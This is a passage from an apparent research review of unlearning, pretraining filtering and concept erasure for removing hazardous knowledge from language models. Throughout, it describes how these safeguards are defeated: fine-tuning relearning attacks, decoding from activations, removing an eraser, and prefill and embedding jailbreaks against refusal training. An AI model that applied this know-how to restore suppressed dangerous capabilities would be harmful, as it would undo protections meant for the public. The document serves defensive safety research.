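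Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a blunter tool. Like Rathi and Radford, they use medicine as the stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier ranks all documents by medical content, and the filter removes the highest-ranking ones until they account for 20 per cent of the corpus's tokens. The most medical quarter of the removed text then gets a second use. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the filtered corpus, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on these documents. In simplified form, with θ for the parameters and ℓ for the loss:

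ordinary step: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ(retained text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(removed medical text)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and c makes the suppression steps larger. Glarou and Jaggi set c to 5 for most models and 3 for the largest.

Suppressing the removed documents goes beyond absence, and in one respect works against it. Suppose some of those documents date the founding of the WHO to 1948. Each suppression step on them lowers the probability the model gives to 1948. The finished model may then rate 1948 as *less* likely than 1949, and somebody who knows about the training could infer the right year from its unusually low rating. Had the documents said 1949, the weights would have been different, so the mutual information between the weights and the year need not be zero. Glarou and Jaggi leave the question of how much medical knowledge remains in their models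 to later work. Their aim is to make the subject hard to learn afterwards. Under one form of fine-tuning attack, their largest model withstood about twenty times as many tokens of training as it would have with filtering alone.

Before any attack, the method reduced performance on medicine far more than on neighbouring subjects. The table shows the change in loss from an unfiltered model, at about one billion parameters. In the three question columns, a higher loss means the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer.

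| Method | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.44 | +1.27 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +0.12 | +1.01 | +3.04 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +0.06 | +0.16 | +1.13 | +4.69 |
| DETER | +0.01 | +0.16 | +0.59 | +4.09 |

DETER raised the loss on medical questions more than three times as much as document filtering did, while raising the loss on biology moderately more. This selectivity depends on model size, however. At 113 million parameters, DETER raised the biology loss by 1.01, about twice as much as filtering did and slightly more than RMU did. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that smaller models take longer to form separate representations of medicine and biology, so suppressing one early in training also suppresses the other. They pretrained each model only once, so there is some doubt about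 how regular the trend is.

Gradient ascent has a reputation for wrecking models when developers apply it after training. Here, ordinary training continues between the suppression steps and can repair some of the damage. The software that updates the weights keeps a running record of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi keep one record for ordinary steps and another for suppression steps. When they used a single record for both in a 113-million-parameter model, the loss rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57 on biology text and by 10.99 instead of 0.47 on medical text. This looked like far stronger suppression, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of an attack.

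DETER also makes the classifier's accuracy more important. An ordinary filter that wrongly flags a harmless document only removes it from training, but DETER trains the model against the document's content if it ranks high enough to enter the suppression set. If the classifier misses a medical document, that document stays in the ordinary training data, and suppression can offset what the model learns from it only as far as the effect spreads beyond the suppression set. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's quality, so nobody yet knows how many such errors the method can tolerate.

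## The case for deleting knowledge after training

Filtering and knowledge localisation only help a developer who knows before training which subjects to keep out. Some problems come to light later, when testers find that a finished model can help with something nobody thought to filter, or when a person demands that a company delete their data. The developer could retrain without the offending text, but Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this is often impractical for language models. Editing the finished model takes far less computation. The method in *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) takes 5 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor and needs a few hundred examples of the unwanted material, whereas a filter has to judge every document in the corpus.

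Under the zero-information definition, an edit that removed every trace of a fact from a model would protect as well as never teaching the model that fact, but such an edit is hard to find.

### Reversing the training signal

Ordinary training lowers the prediction loss, which is −log p when the model gives probability p to the right answer. Gradient ascent raises that loss on the forget set instead. Because the same changes can damage everything else the model does, many versions add ordinary training on the retain set. The combination is called gradient difference:

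Loss = −Loss_forget + α·Loss_retain

Here α sets how strongly the second term protects other knowledge.

Gradient ascent keeps changing a model's weights for as long as it runs, because its steps don't shrink as it succeeds. In a simple classifier, each step moves the score of the right answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. Ordinary training raises p towards 1, so the steps shrink, but gradient ascent lowers it towards 0, so the steps grow and are largest once the model has stopped giving the answer. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their experiments, the model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish. Stopping early can prevent this, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

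Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a technique that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO uses only the worse ones, which here are the answers in the forget set. If the original model gave such an answer the probability p₀, and the current model gives it p, the loss for that answer is

Loss_NPO = (2/β)·log(1 + (p/p₀)^β).

Minimising this loss moves the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies each answer's contribution by

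w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

At the start p equals p₀, so w is 1. With β set to 1, w drops to about 0.18 once the answer has a tenth of its original probability, so training concentrates on answers the model still gives. A smaller β makes w fall more slowly, and as β approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

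They tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it forget some of them, and compare its answers statistically with those of a model that was never trained on the forgotten ones. When the model had to forget 10 per cent of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed this comparison while largely preserving general ability. The resulting model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors. The retain term improved forgetting as well as general ability, perhaps because it preserved the form of an answer while NPO changed the facts in it. However, the comparison covers only the models' outputs.

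### Training on substitute answers

A developer can also avoid gradient ascent by training the model in the usual way on a different answer, such as "I don't know" or a wrong option from a multiple-choice question. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say they don't know tended to say so on common-sense questions too.

In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on wrong answer options, and its accuracy on the dates of twentieth-century events fell from 63.2 to 18.3 per cent. That is worse than guessing, so the model may have been identifying the right date and avoiding it. Fine-tuning it on the dates of other events, which could not have taught it the dates in the test, then raised its accuracy to 65.8 per cent. Deeb and Roger, who devised this retraining test, had used it to recover 88 per cent of models'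 original accuracy after unlearning.

### Why an unlikely answer may still be stored

A model's answer depends on what its weights store and how it retrieves it, and training can make the answer less likely by changing either. The feed-forward part of each layer works roughly like a lookup table. Its first half compares the incoming activations with learned patterns and gives each pattern a coefficient. Its second half stores a value vector for each pattern, and each vector makes certain words more likely. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. To stop a model from answering "1948", training could rewrite the value vectors that promote "1948", or leave them unchanged and reduce their coefficients.

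In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) investigated which of these happens. They used gradient difference and a preference-training method to make two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo, each forget ten well-known concepts. They then restored one kind of component from the original model, five layers at a time, and measured how far the output scores returned to their original values. A recovery score of 0 means no return, and 1 means a complete return.

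Restoring the value vectors left the score below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more, and restoring the output of the attention components as well raised the peak above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning had changed how the models retrieved the knowledge but left the knowledge itself in place.

The high scores call for some caution because the restored coefficients came from the original model as it computed the answer, so they may have carried part of that answer. The result for the value vectors doesn't have this problem. If unlearning had worked by rewriting those vectors, restoring the original ones should have made some difference.

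Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that even ideal outputs don't prove that knowledge has been deleted. They pretrained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's output probabilities, on both Korean and English text, until almost no difference remained. No unlearning method that works on outputs could do better. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. They also trained a third model to reproduce the same outputs, starting from random weights. It behaved like the retrained bilingual model and differed from it only in its starting weights, but it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

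### Copying the behaviour into new weights

This result suggests distillation as a remedy. Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's output probabilities, and developers already use it to make smaller models that cost less to run. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to each teacher, then distilled it into a student that started with random weights. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

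Distillation removes only the knowledge that the teacher stores but no longer reveals in its outputs. If gradient ascent has made the right answer suspiciously unlikely, as DETER's suppression steps can, a student that closely copies the teacher's probabilities may also copy this clue to the answer. The quality of the teacher also mattered in the experiments. In a test where the target was multiplication and division, the best teacher still got 1.3 per cent of the problems right, and distilling it worked well. A teacher treated with RMU got 6.8 per cent right, and its student was less robust.

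Training a student from scratch gives up much of the saving that made unlearning attractive. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore developed a version called UNDO, which only partly randomises the unlearned model before distilling into it:

θ_student = (1 − a)·θ_unlearned + a·b·N

N is random noise, b sets its size, and a sets how much of the old weights to discard. Raising a makes the capability harder to relearn, but the student then needs more training to regain its other abilities. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and needed labels on only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, so most of the saving is in labelling.

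The results for dangerous knowledge were weaker. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested UNDO on WMDP with the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, shrinking the weights by a quarter and adding no noise. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general-knowledge test was 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

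### Unlearning one block at a time

Guo and colleagues designed KUnBR to address Hong and colleagues' finding without training a new model. They use the term "cover layers" for layers that learn to block an answer, and argue that these layers also keep the training signal from reaching the knowledge behind them.

KUnBR first applies gradient difference to the whole model. It then estimates each layer's "knowledge density", which is the average size of the loss gradient for that layer's parameters on the forget set, as a share of the total over all layers. It groups neighbouring layers into blocks and selects the densest. It moves a selected block into a copy of the original model, freezes every other layer, and runs gradient difference again. Because the surrounding layers were never trained to suppress the answer and are now frozen, only changes inside the block can make the answer less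 likely. KUnBR then returns the block to the unlearned model.

On Llama 3, gradient difference alone cut accuracy on WMDP questions from 65.6 to 30.5 per cent, but an attack that fine-tuned the model on other questions from the set brought it back to 62.4. With reinsertion, accuracy was 29.2 per cent after unlearning and 38.8 after the same attack. Reinsertion clearly helped, but it is less clear that it did so by finding where the knowledge was. A large gradient shows that changing a layer would affect the answer, but that layer may not store the knowledge. The measure rose sharply in the last two layers, and Guo and colleagues excluded them because they thought the rise came from those layers' role in producing output. A block might also learn to suppress knowledge that it still contains. Guo and colleagues reply that the method still works with blocks as small as one layer, but on the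 questions about historical dates, accuracy after the attack ranged from 15 to 50 per cent depending on the number and size of the blocks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, look for the hiding mechanism in individual parameters. They argue that unlearning creates suppressors out of parameters that had played no part in producing an answer. Their method, FDCU, identifies these parameters and limits how much they can change. On a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on WMDP biology was 30.9 per cent after unlearning and 31.5 after an attack. With an earlier method, whose loss function FDCU borrows, accuracy rose from 31.4 to 32.3, so blocking the suppressors can account for only a small part of this robustness.

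### Editing only what is specific to the forget set

RepSelect starts from a different explanation. Sondej and colleagues split a model's activations on hazardous biology text into principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. The top directions corresponded to general terms such as "virus" and "RNA" and common words such as "the". Lower ones responded to narrow content, such as the name of a particular viral strain. In Llama 3.1, the top 50 directions also accounted for 36.4 per cent of the variation on harmless text, so changing them damages general ability.

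An attacker's fine-tuning changes the same directions. Among the directions Sondej and colleagues analysed, the top 50 received 34 per cent of the attacker's change to the weights, measured by size, and 33 to 41 per cent of the change made by older unlearning methods. They received about 6 per cent of RepSelect's change.

The method first trains a small temporary adapter on the forget set, to bring out behaviour that the model might not show by default. With the adapter active, it passes through the forget set once and adds up the gradients that would make the unwanted text less likely. It finds the 512 strongest directions in this total and scales each one down by

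λ_min / λ_i,

where λ_i is the strength of direction i and λ_min that of the weakest of the 512. This nearly eliminates the strongest shared directions and leaves everything outside the 512 as it was. RepSelect applies the scaling to both the input and the output side of each weight matrix, changes the weights in a single step, and discards the adapter.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five datasets. Three datasets covered knowledge (biology, cybersecurity and facts about famous people) and two covered tendencies (flattering users and encouraging cruelty to animals). They stopped each method when its effect on ordinary text reached the same small limit. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the reduction in the probability of unwanted answers after ten rounds of fine-tuning by an attacker was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five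 older methods. On Llama 3.1, the average probability per token of the correct biology answers was 0.017 after unlearning and peaked at 0.033 during the attack. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and targeted the directions it had changed did worse than one who fine-tuned normally.

The ratios are so large partly because the older methods achieved little within the limit. On biology, NPO and RMU barely changed the answers even before the attack. For cruelty to animals, RepSelect's reduction was only about 13 per cent per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds over a 50-token answer, reducing its probability to about 0.1 per cent of the original. But that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can word the same advice in many ways.

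The forget set for biology also contained paraphrases of every fact in the test. The results show that RepSelect can suppress facts on a developer's list very durably, but they don't show how it affects related facts that the developer left out. Sondej and colleagues also had no version of Llama 3.1 trained without the material, so they couldn't judge whether the remaining probability reflects stored knowledge or ordinary inference.

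### Damage to harmless knowledge

Inexpensive editing is much less appealing if it also removes knowledge people need. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that much knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity has both good and bad uses, so removing it could seriously harm the good ones. Hong and colleagues had already seen such damage. The more unlearning changed their models' answers about the target concepts, the more it also changed their answers about unrelated ones.

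Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, searched for losses that standard tests miss. They define a knowledge hole as a valid, harmless question outside the forget set that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly. To find holes among adjacent questions, they had a language model take keywords from the harmful examples and write harmless questions about them. To find holes among latent questions, they trained another model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding valid questions that the unlearned model failed.

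The researchers tested RMU on hazardous biology and tested three other methods on 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons. A separate language model graded each answer from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant the answer was gibberish or incomplete.

| Method | Mean grade on adjacent questions, before and after | Adjacent answers graded 1 | Latent answers graded 1 | General-knowledge test, before and after |
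|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training and mismatched answers | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
| NPO with retain training | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The latent figures are not failure rates for ordinary use, because the search kept only questions on which the model had failed. The adjacent questions are a fairer test, because Ko and colleagues wrote them without reference to any particular unlearned model. Between a third and three quarters of the answers to these questions were still useless, though the general-knowledge score hardly changed. The RMU model failed, for example, on a question about how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine and biochemistry.

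Ko and colleagues then tried to repair the model in the first row by fine-tuning it on the questions they had found. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the worst failures on the adjacent set, but the share of harmful responses to the original harmful prompts rose from zero to 10 per cent. Training the model to match the original model's output probabilities left fewer new failures, but raised that share to 90 per cent. The repair used only harmless questions, so the ability to produce the harmful answers must have been largely intact beforehand.

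They also tried adding the discovered questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning from the beginning. Over three rounds the model gave no harmful responses, but the share of adjacent answers graded 1 went from 38.5 per cent to 8.1, then 65.2, then 27.6. In each round a new search found latent questions on which at least 87 per cent of the answers got the lowest grade.

### Depth varies within a single method

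Defenders of unlearning can still claim that an edited model may reach absence, or come close enough for practical purposes. The best candidates are student models distilled from random weights, because those weights contain nothing about the target at the start. Knowing which method was used is not enough to support the claim for a particular model, as Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) found in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*.

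One test inserts an unlearned model's activations into the original model and checks whether the original can still recover the answer from them. A score of 0 means it recovers the answer as well as from its own activations, and a score of 1 means it does no better than with activations from a model that never trained on the forget set. Researchers scored 150 models, produced with eight methods, on TOFU's invented authors. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had trained on the forget set from models that hadn't. One NPO model scored 0.62, while another, trained at a higher learning rate, scored about 0.82.

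A high score shows only that the original model can't recover the answer. Another reader might, so the score doesn't establish absence. Researchers had also added the facts by fine-tuning, and Sondej and colleagues avoid such facts because they may make unlearning look more robust than it is. Even so, scores varied widely by question type within a single model. A model that had learned to reply "I don't know" averaged 0.62 on yes-or-no questions and less than 0.05 on every other type, including names and book titles.

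## The case for making knowledge unreadable inside the model

Hong and colleagues found that unlearning had changed how models retrieved knowledge but left the knowledge in place, and they counted this against the methods. A developer could aim for that result, though. Stored knowledge affects an answer only if some layer retrieves it and later layers can read the result. Disrupting either step stops the answer, without the developer having to find every parameter that helps store the fact.

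*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that attackers can always try another wording to get past refusal training, but whatever the attack, the model must pass through the internal states that produce harmful text. If training has made those states useless, the developer only has to anticipate the harmful outputs, not every input that might trigger them.

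Two lines of research try to make knowledge unreadable inside the model. Concept erasure, which grew out of work on fairness, edits activations directly, and theorems establish what a reader cannot extract from the edited activations. RMU and circuit breaking instead retrain the model's weights, and the evidence for them is experimental.

### A formal definition of unreadable

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, wanted to stop models from using concepts such as a person's gender. Let X be the activation vector for a randomly chosen input, and Z the label that the concept has for that input. Let V be a class of predictors, each of which turns an activation vector into a guess about Z, and let ℓ be a loss that penalises bad guesses. Then X guards Z against V if, for every loss ℓ in a chosen set,

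min over η in V of E[ℓ(η(X), Z)] = min over b of E[ℓ(b, Z)].

The right-hand side is the loss of the best constant guess. If 60 per cent of a set of biographies describe women, that guess is a 60 per cent chance of "woman" for every biography. Guardedness means that no predictor in the class achieves a lower loss than this by using the activations.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, express the same idea in bits. They write H_V(Z) for the lowest average logarithmic loss that a predictor in V can reach without seeing X, and H_V(Z | X) for the lowest it can reach after seeing X. The difference is the V-information:

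I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information, the quantity in Deeb and Roger's definition of absence. Deeb and Roger apply it to the weights, asking whether they would differ in a world where the WHO began in 1949. Guardedness instead concerns the activations at one point in the network, and compares one input with another. A layer's activations can therefore guard a fact perfectly while the weights that feed into that layer still contain it.

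Belrose and colleagues reason that a model cannot use a concept if no predictor in a class V can extract information about it from the model's activations, provided that V is expressive enough compared with the model's own later layers. Much of the dispute about erasure concerns whether V is expressive enough.

### Why zero covariance stops every linear reader

The central result of *LEACE* is that activations guard a concept against all linear predictors, η(x) = Ax + b, under convex losses exactly when the concept has zero covariance with every component of the activation vector. Convex losses include the usual ones for training classifiers.

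For a concept with two values, 0 and 1, the proof is short. Let p be the probability that Z = 1. Then

Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X]·E[Z] = p·(E[X | Z = 1] − E[X]).

The covariance is therefore zero exactly when inputs with Z = 1 have the same average activations as all other inputs.

Suppose both groups have the same average, E[X]. A linear predictor's average prediction is then A·E[X] + b in both groups. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that always guessing A·E[X] + b gives an average loss in each group no higher than the predictor's. Therefore, no linear predictor beats the best constant.

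Conversely, suppose no linear predictor beats the best constant under the logistic loss. Then, starting from A = 0 and the constant guess p, no small change to A can lower the loss, so the derivative with respect to A must be zero there. That derivative is

E[(p − Z)·X] = −Cov(X, Z),

so the covariance is zero. Belrose and colleagues prove the result for any number of classes.

This turns erasure into algebra. Write Σ_XZ for the covariance between the activations and the concept. If an eraser replaces x with Px + b, the new covariance is PΣ_XZ, so the eraser works exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. Setting P to zero would satisfy this but would wipe out everything else as well. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the eraser that satisfies the condition while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by mean squared distance:

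r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation vector. The formula works from right to left:

1. *Whitening.* The matrix W, the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix, stretches and rotates the centred activations until every direction has the same variance and no two directions correlate.
2. *Projection.* Q keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies along directions correlated with the concept. A two-valued concept has one such direction.
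3. *Return.* W⁺ reverses the whitening, which gives the part of the original vector to subtract.

A small example shows why whitening helps. Let n and Z each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let the activations be (n, n + Z). Only the second component correlates with Z. A plain projection would delete that component and leave (n, 0). LEACE also uses the correlation between the two components, which gives r(x) = (n, n). This removes Z and keeps n, the harmless part of the second component.

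In a test on short biographies, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Logistic regression could then predict a person's gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. In another test, LEACE removed 17 dimensions of the activations to erase information about parts of speech (noun, verb and so on). An older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it uses, removed 360 dimensions and still left the parts of speech partly predictable.

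### Scrubbing every layer

Later layers can recompute a concept that was erased at an earlier one, so Belrose and colleagues also developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE throughout the network. Each eraser changes the activations that reach later layers, so they fit the erasers in sequence rather than fitting them all on the original model. They fit an eraser to the activations entering the first layer, apply it, run that layer on the edited activations, fit the next eraser to the output, and continue through the last layer.

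Researchers scrubbed information about parts of speech from LLaMA and Pythia models and measured how well the models still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score rose from 0.62 to 1.96, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's score rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 it would get by guessing from word frequencies alone.

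These models evidently depended on linearly readable information about grammar. But grammar affects nearly every word, so the experiment doesn't show how much scrubbing a narrow subject would harm a model's performance. Belrose and colleagues propose testing much narrower concepts next.

### A concept that a linear reader misses

Suppose the activations consist of two independent fair bits, a and b, and the concept is z = a XOR b, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The product az equals 1 only when a = 1 and b = 0, which happens a quarter of the time. So

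Cov(a, z) = E[az] − E[a]·E[z] = ¼ − ½·½ = 0,

and the same holds for b. By the theorem, (a, b) guards z against every linear predictor. LEACE would leave these activations untouched, since it has no covariance to remove. Yet the two bits determine z completely, and a network with one hidden unit, h = max(0, a + b − 1), can compute it.

| a | b | z | Best linear prediction | h | Network output, a + b − 2h |
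|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 |

The fitted linear reader can only guess in each case and scores 50 per cent, while the small network scores 100 per cent. The theorem limits the reader's expected loss, but it does not hold every linear rule to 50 per cent accuracy. For example, somebody who already knew the pattern could set a linear threshold by hand, "answer 1 unless both bits are 0", and get three of the four cases right.

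A claim of inaccessibility has to specify which readers it covers, because stopping all linear readers only requires the groups to have the same average activations, while stopping every reader requires their activations to have the same distribution.

The choice of class matters for real models because their later layers aren't linear. Belrose and colleagues reply that networks seem to encode many features along straight directions, so linear erasure may be enough in practice. He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on photographs of faces in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from the representations of four image models, then trained attackers to recover them. Each attacker's score was the probability that it ranked a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so guessing would score 0.5. On new photographs, linear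 attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, while small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

Fine-tuning is so effective against inaccessibility because it changes the layers that read the information. Later layers that have never learned the unit h can learn it from a modest number of examples, which need not include the secret itself, as with the scrambled WHO model. Fine-tuning the layers before the erasure point can also help, because they can start to supply the product ab as a third feature, and z = a + b − 2ab is linear in a, b and ab. Against LEACE, an attacker who holds the weights can more simply delete the eraser, since it is an extra step in the computation.

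### RMU: pushing activations towards one vector

RMU and circuit breaking leave no separate step to delete, because they train the disruption into the weights. RMU fine-tunes a few of the lower layers. In the notation of *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), slightly simplified, it minimises

Loss = E_forget[‖M_θ(t) − c·u‖²] + α·E_retain[‖M_θ(t) − M_ref(t)‖²].

M_θ(t) is the trained model's activation vector for a token t at a chosen layer, and M_ref(t) is the original model's. Both averages run over all the tokens in the text.

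The first term applies to the forget set. It pulls the activation for every token towards the same target, c·u, where u is a random direction that the developer draws once, before training, and c sets the target's magnitude. The later layers have never received anything like this vector, so they cannot use it. The second term, weighted by α, keeps activations on the retain set where they were. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) used c = 7.5, α = 1,200 and only 150 training steps on Zephyr. Adaptive RMU, a variant that *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes, sets c separately for each text in proportion to the size of the original activations.

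*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords: once the model detects a hazardous concept, it distorts the activations for all the tokens that follow. The model therefore still has to recognise dangerous biology for the distortion to begin.

If the first term reached zero, RMU would do better than LEACE at the layer where it acts, because every token of forget-set text would have the same activation vector and no reader can tell identical vectors apart. In practice the term only becomes small, and small differences between activations can still carry a lot of information. If training shrank all the differences to a thousandth of their size, a reader could undo this by multiplying them by a thousand. This fits the finding by Reisizadeh and colleagues that decoders could recover substantial text from RMU models. It also fits the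 result in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), where retraining brought an RMU model's accuracy back up from 28.7 to 54.6 per cent.

### Circuit breaking: turning activations away from where they were

Zou and colleagues started from RMU and changed the target. A fixed random vector needs careful tuning of its size, and in their experiments RMU's loss failed to converge. Their method, representation rerouting, asks only that the new activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the old ones. At step t out of T, the loss is

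Loss = κ(1 − t/2T)·max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) + κ(t/2T)·‖g_old − g_new‖.

The vectors h_old and h_new are the activations on harmful text in the original model and the trained one, and g_old and g_new are the same for harmless text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum with zero stops training from pushing the vectors past a right angle. The second term preserves harmless behaviour by penalising the distance between g_old and g_new. The constant κ sets the overall scale, and the fractions shift the weight during training from the first term alone to both terms equally. Training changes only a LoRA adapter.

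Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful training text and kept only the answers. A model with good refusal training would decline a harmful request, so its activations would be those of a refusal. Training on the harmful answers alone put the model into the state they wanted to break. They also added refusals to the harmless set so that the model would keep declining in the normal way when it detected a harmful request.

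On an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent across ten conditions, nine of which involved an attack. It fell from 84.9 to 3.3 per cent when the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's reply, and from 80.4 to 9.6 per cent when the attacker optimised the numerical input directly. A score for ordinary conversation fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00. None of these attacks was in the training data, which supports the claim that the method doesn't depend on foreseeing them. Developers do still need to anticipate the subject of harmful requests. Models that Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm were well protected in that category, but their protection in other categories depended largely on how similar those were to the first.

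They also tried reading the activations without changing them, using a probe that stops the reply when it detects a harmful state. On a smaller set of attacks against Llama 3, the attack success rate was 9.0 per cent with a linear probe, 6.8 per cent with a small neural network probe and 3.1 per cent with rerouting. The attackers didn't know about the probe, so the comparison overstates its effectiveness.

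Another weakness of rerouting is that its loss can be zero even when the activations keep all their information. For example, splitting an activation's components into pairs and rotating each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (−x₂, x₁), makes the new vector perpendicular to the old one. This fully satisfies the harmful-text term. The later layers, which were trained on the old arrangement, produce nonsense, but a linear reader trained on the new arrangement recovers everything. The loss therefore measures how poorly the activations match the existing later layers rather than how much information remains. Nobody has shown that training finds a solution like this.

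Unlike RMU and circuit breaking, LEACE uses a formula to meet its condition exactly, and that condition covers every linear reader, including ones that nobody has trained yet. The other two methods reduce a loss over a limited number of steps, and no theorem connects the loss they reach with what any class of readers can extract. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) proves a theorem about circuit breaking, but the theorem only shows that the loss is a special case of the triplet loss, which pulls some representations together and pushes others apart.

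*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also tests projection on an unlearning benchmark, reporting lower WMDP accuracy for a method based on null-space projection than for RMU. This result measures the model's answers, not what any class of readers can recover from its internals.

### How far the guarantees reach

A language model's output step alone can recover a concept that linear erasure has removed. Researchers had argued that it couldn't, because each word's score is a linear function of the last activations, but picking the largest score is not a linear operation. Ravfogel and colleagues found the flaw with a layout much like the XOR example. Four clusters of activations sit at the corners of a square centred on zero, and the concept is the same at opposite corners and different at neighbouring ones. Each of four output classes has a weight vector that points at one corner.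 If the vectors are long enough, the softmax picks the right corner almost every time, and the corner reveals the concept.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that this can't happen when the concept and the output each have only two values and the predictor is simplified so that it can express only two levels of confidence. That result may cover a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but it doesn't cover one that chooses among many thousands of words.

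Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no feasible method can guard against nonlinear readers in general without destroying other content, unless the developer knows in detail how the data came about. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case activations could hold the concept in encrypted form. Earlier attempts gave them some reason for pessimism, because erasers fitted to stop one family of nonlinear readers had often failed against another.

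Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, offer the most direct reply so far. They train an encoder that turns the activations X into a new vector V, and a decoder that has to rebuild X from V and the concept's label C. The loss is

Loss = reconstruction error + λ·HSIC(V, C),

where HSIC is a measure of dependence that, with suitable settings, is zero only if V and C are fully independent. The decoder gets the label for free, so the encoder has no need to keep it. If V really is independent of C, no reader of any kind can beat the constant guess. The theorem adds that if the reconstruction is also perfect, V has kept as much other information as any concept-free vector could.

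The method can handle the XOR example, where LEACE does nothing. The encoder can keep a and drop b, because a alone is independent of z and the decoder can rebuild b from a and z.

The assumptions are demanding, however. The activations must arise one-to-one from the concept and some remaining content, and that content must be statistically independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues also note that the guarantee applies to representations that meet the two conditions, and that training may not produce such representations. Their theorem is therefore compatible with the conjecture. In their experiments on BERT, a classifier could recover gender from the biographies only about 56 per cent of the time, roughly chance, while predictions of profession remained about 74 per cent accurate, compared with 61 per cent for the best earlier method. In the comparison they report on a small LLaMA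 model, gender was still predictable about 63 per cent of the time.

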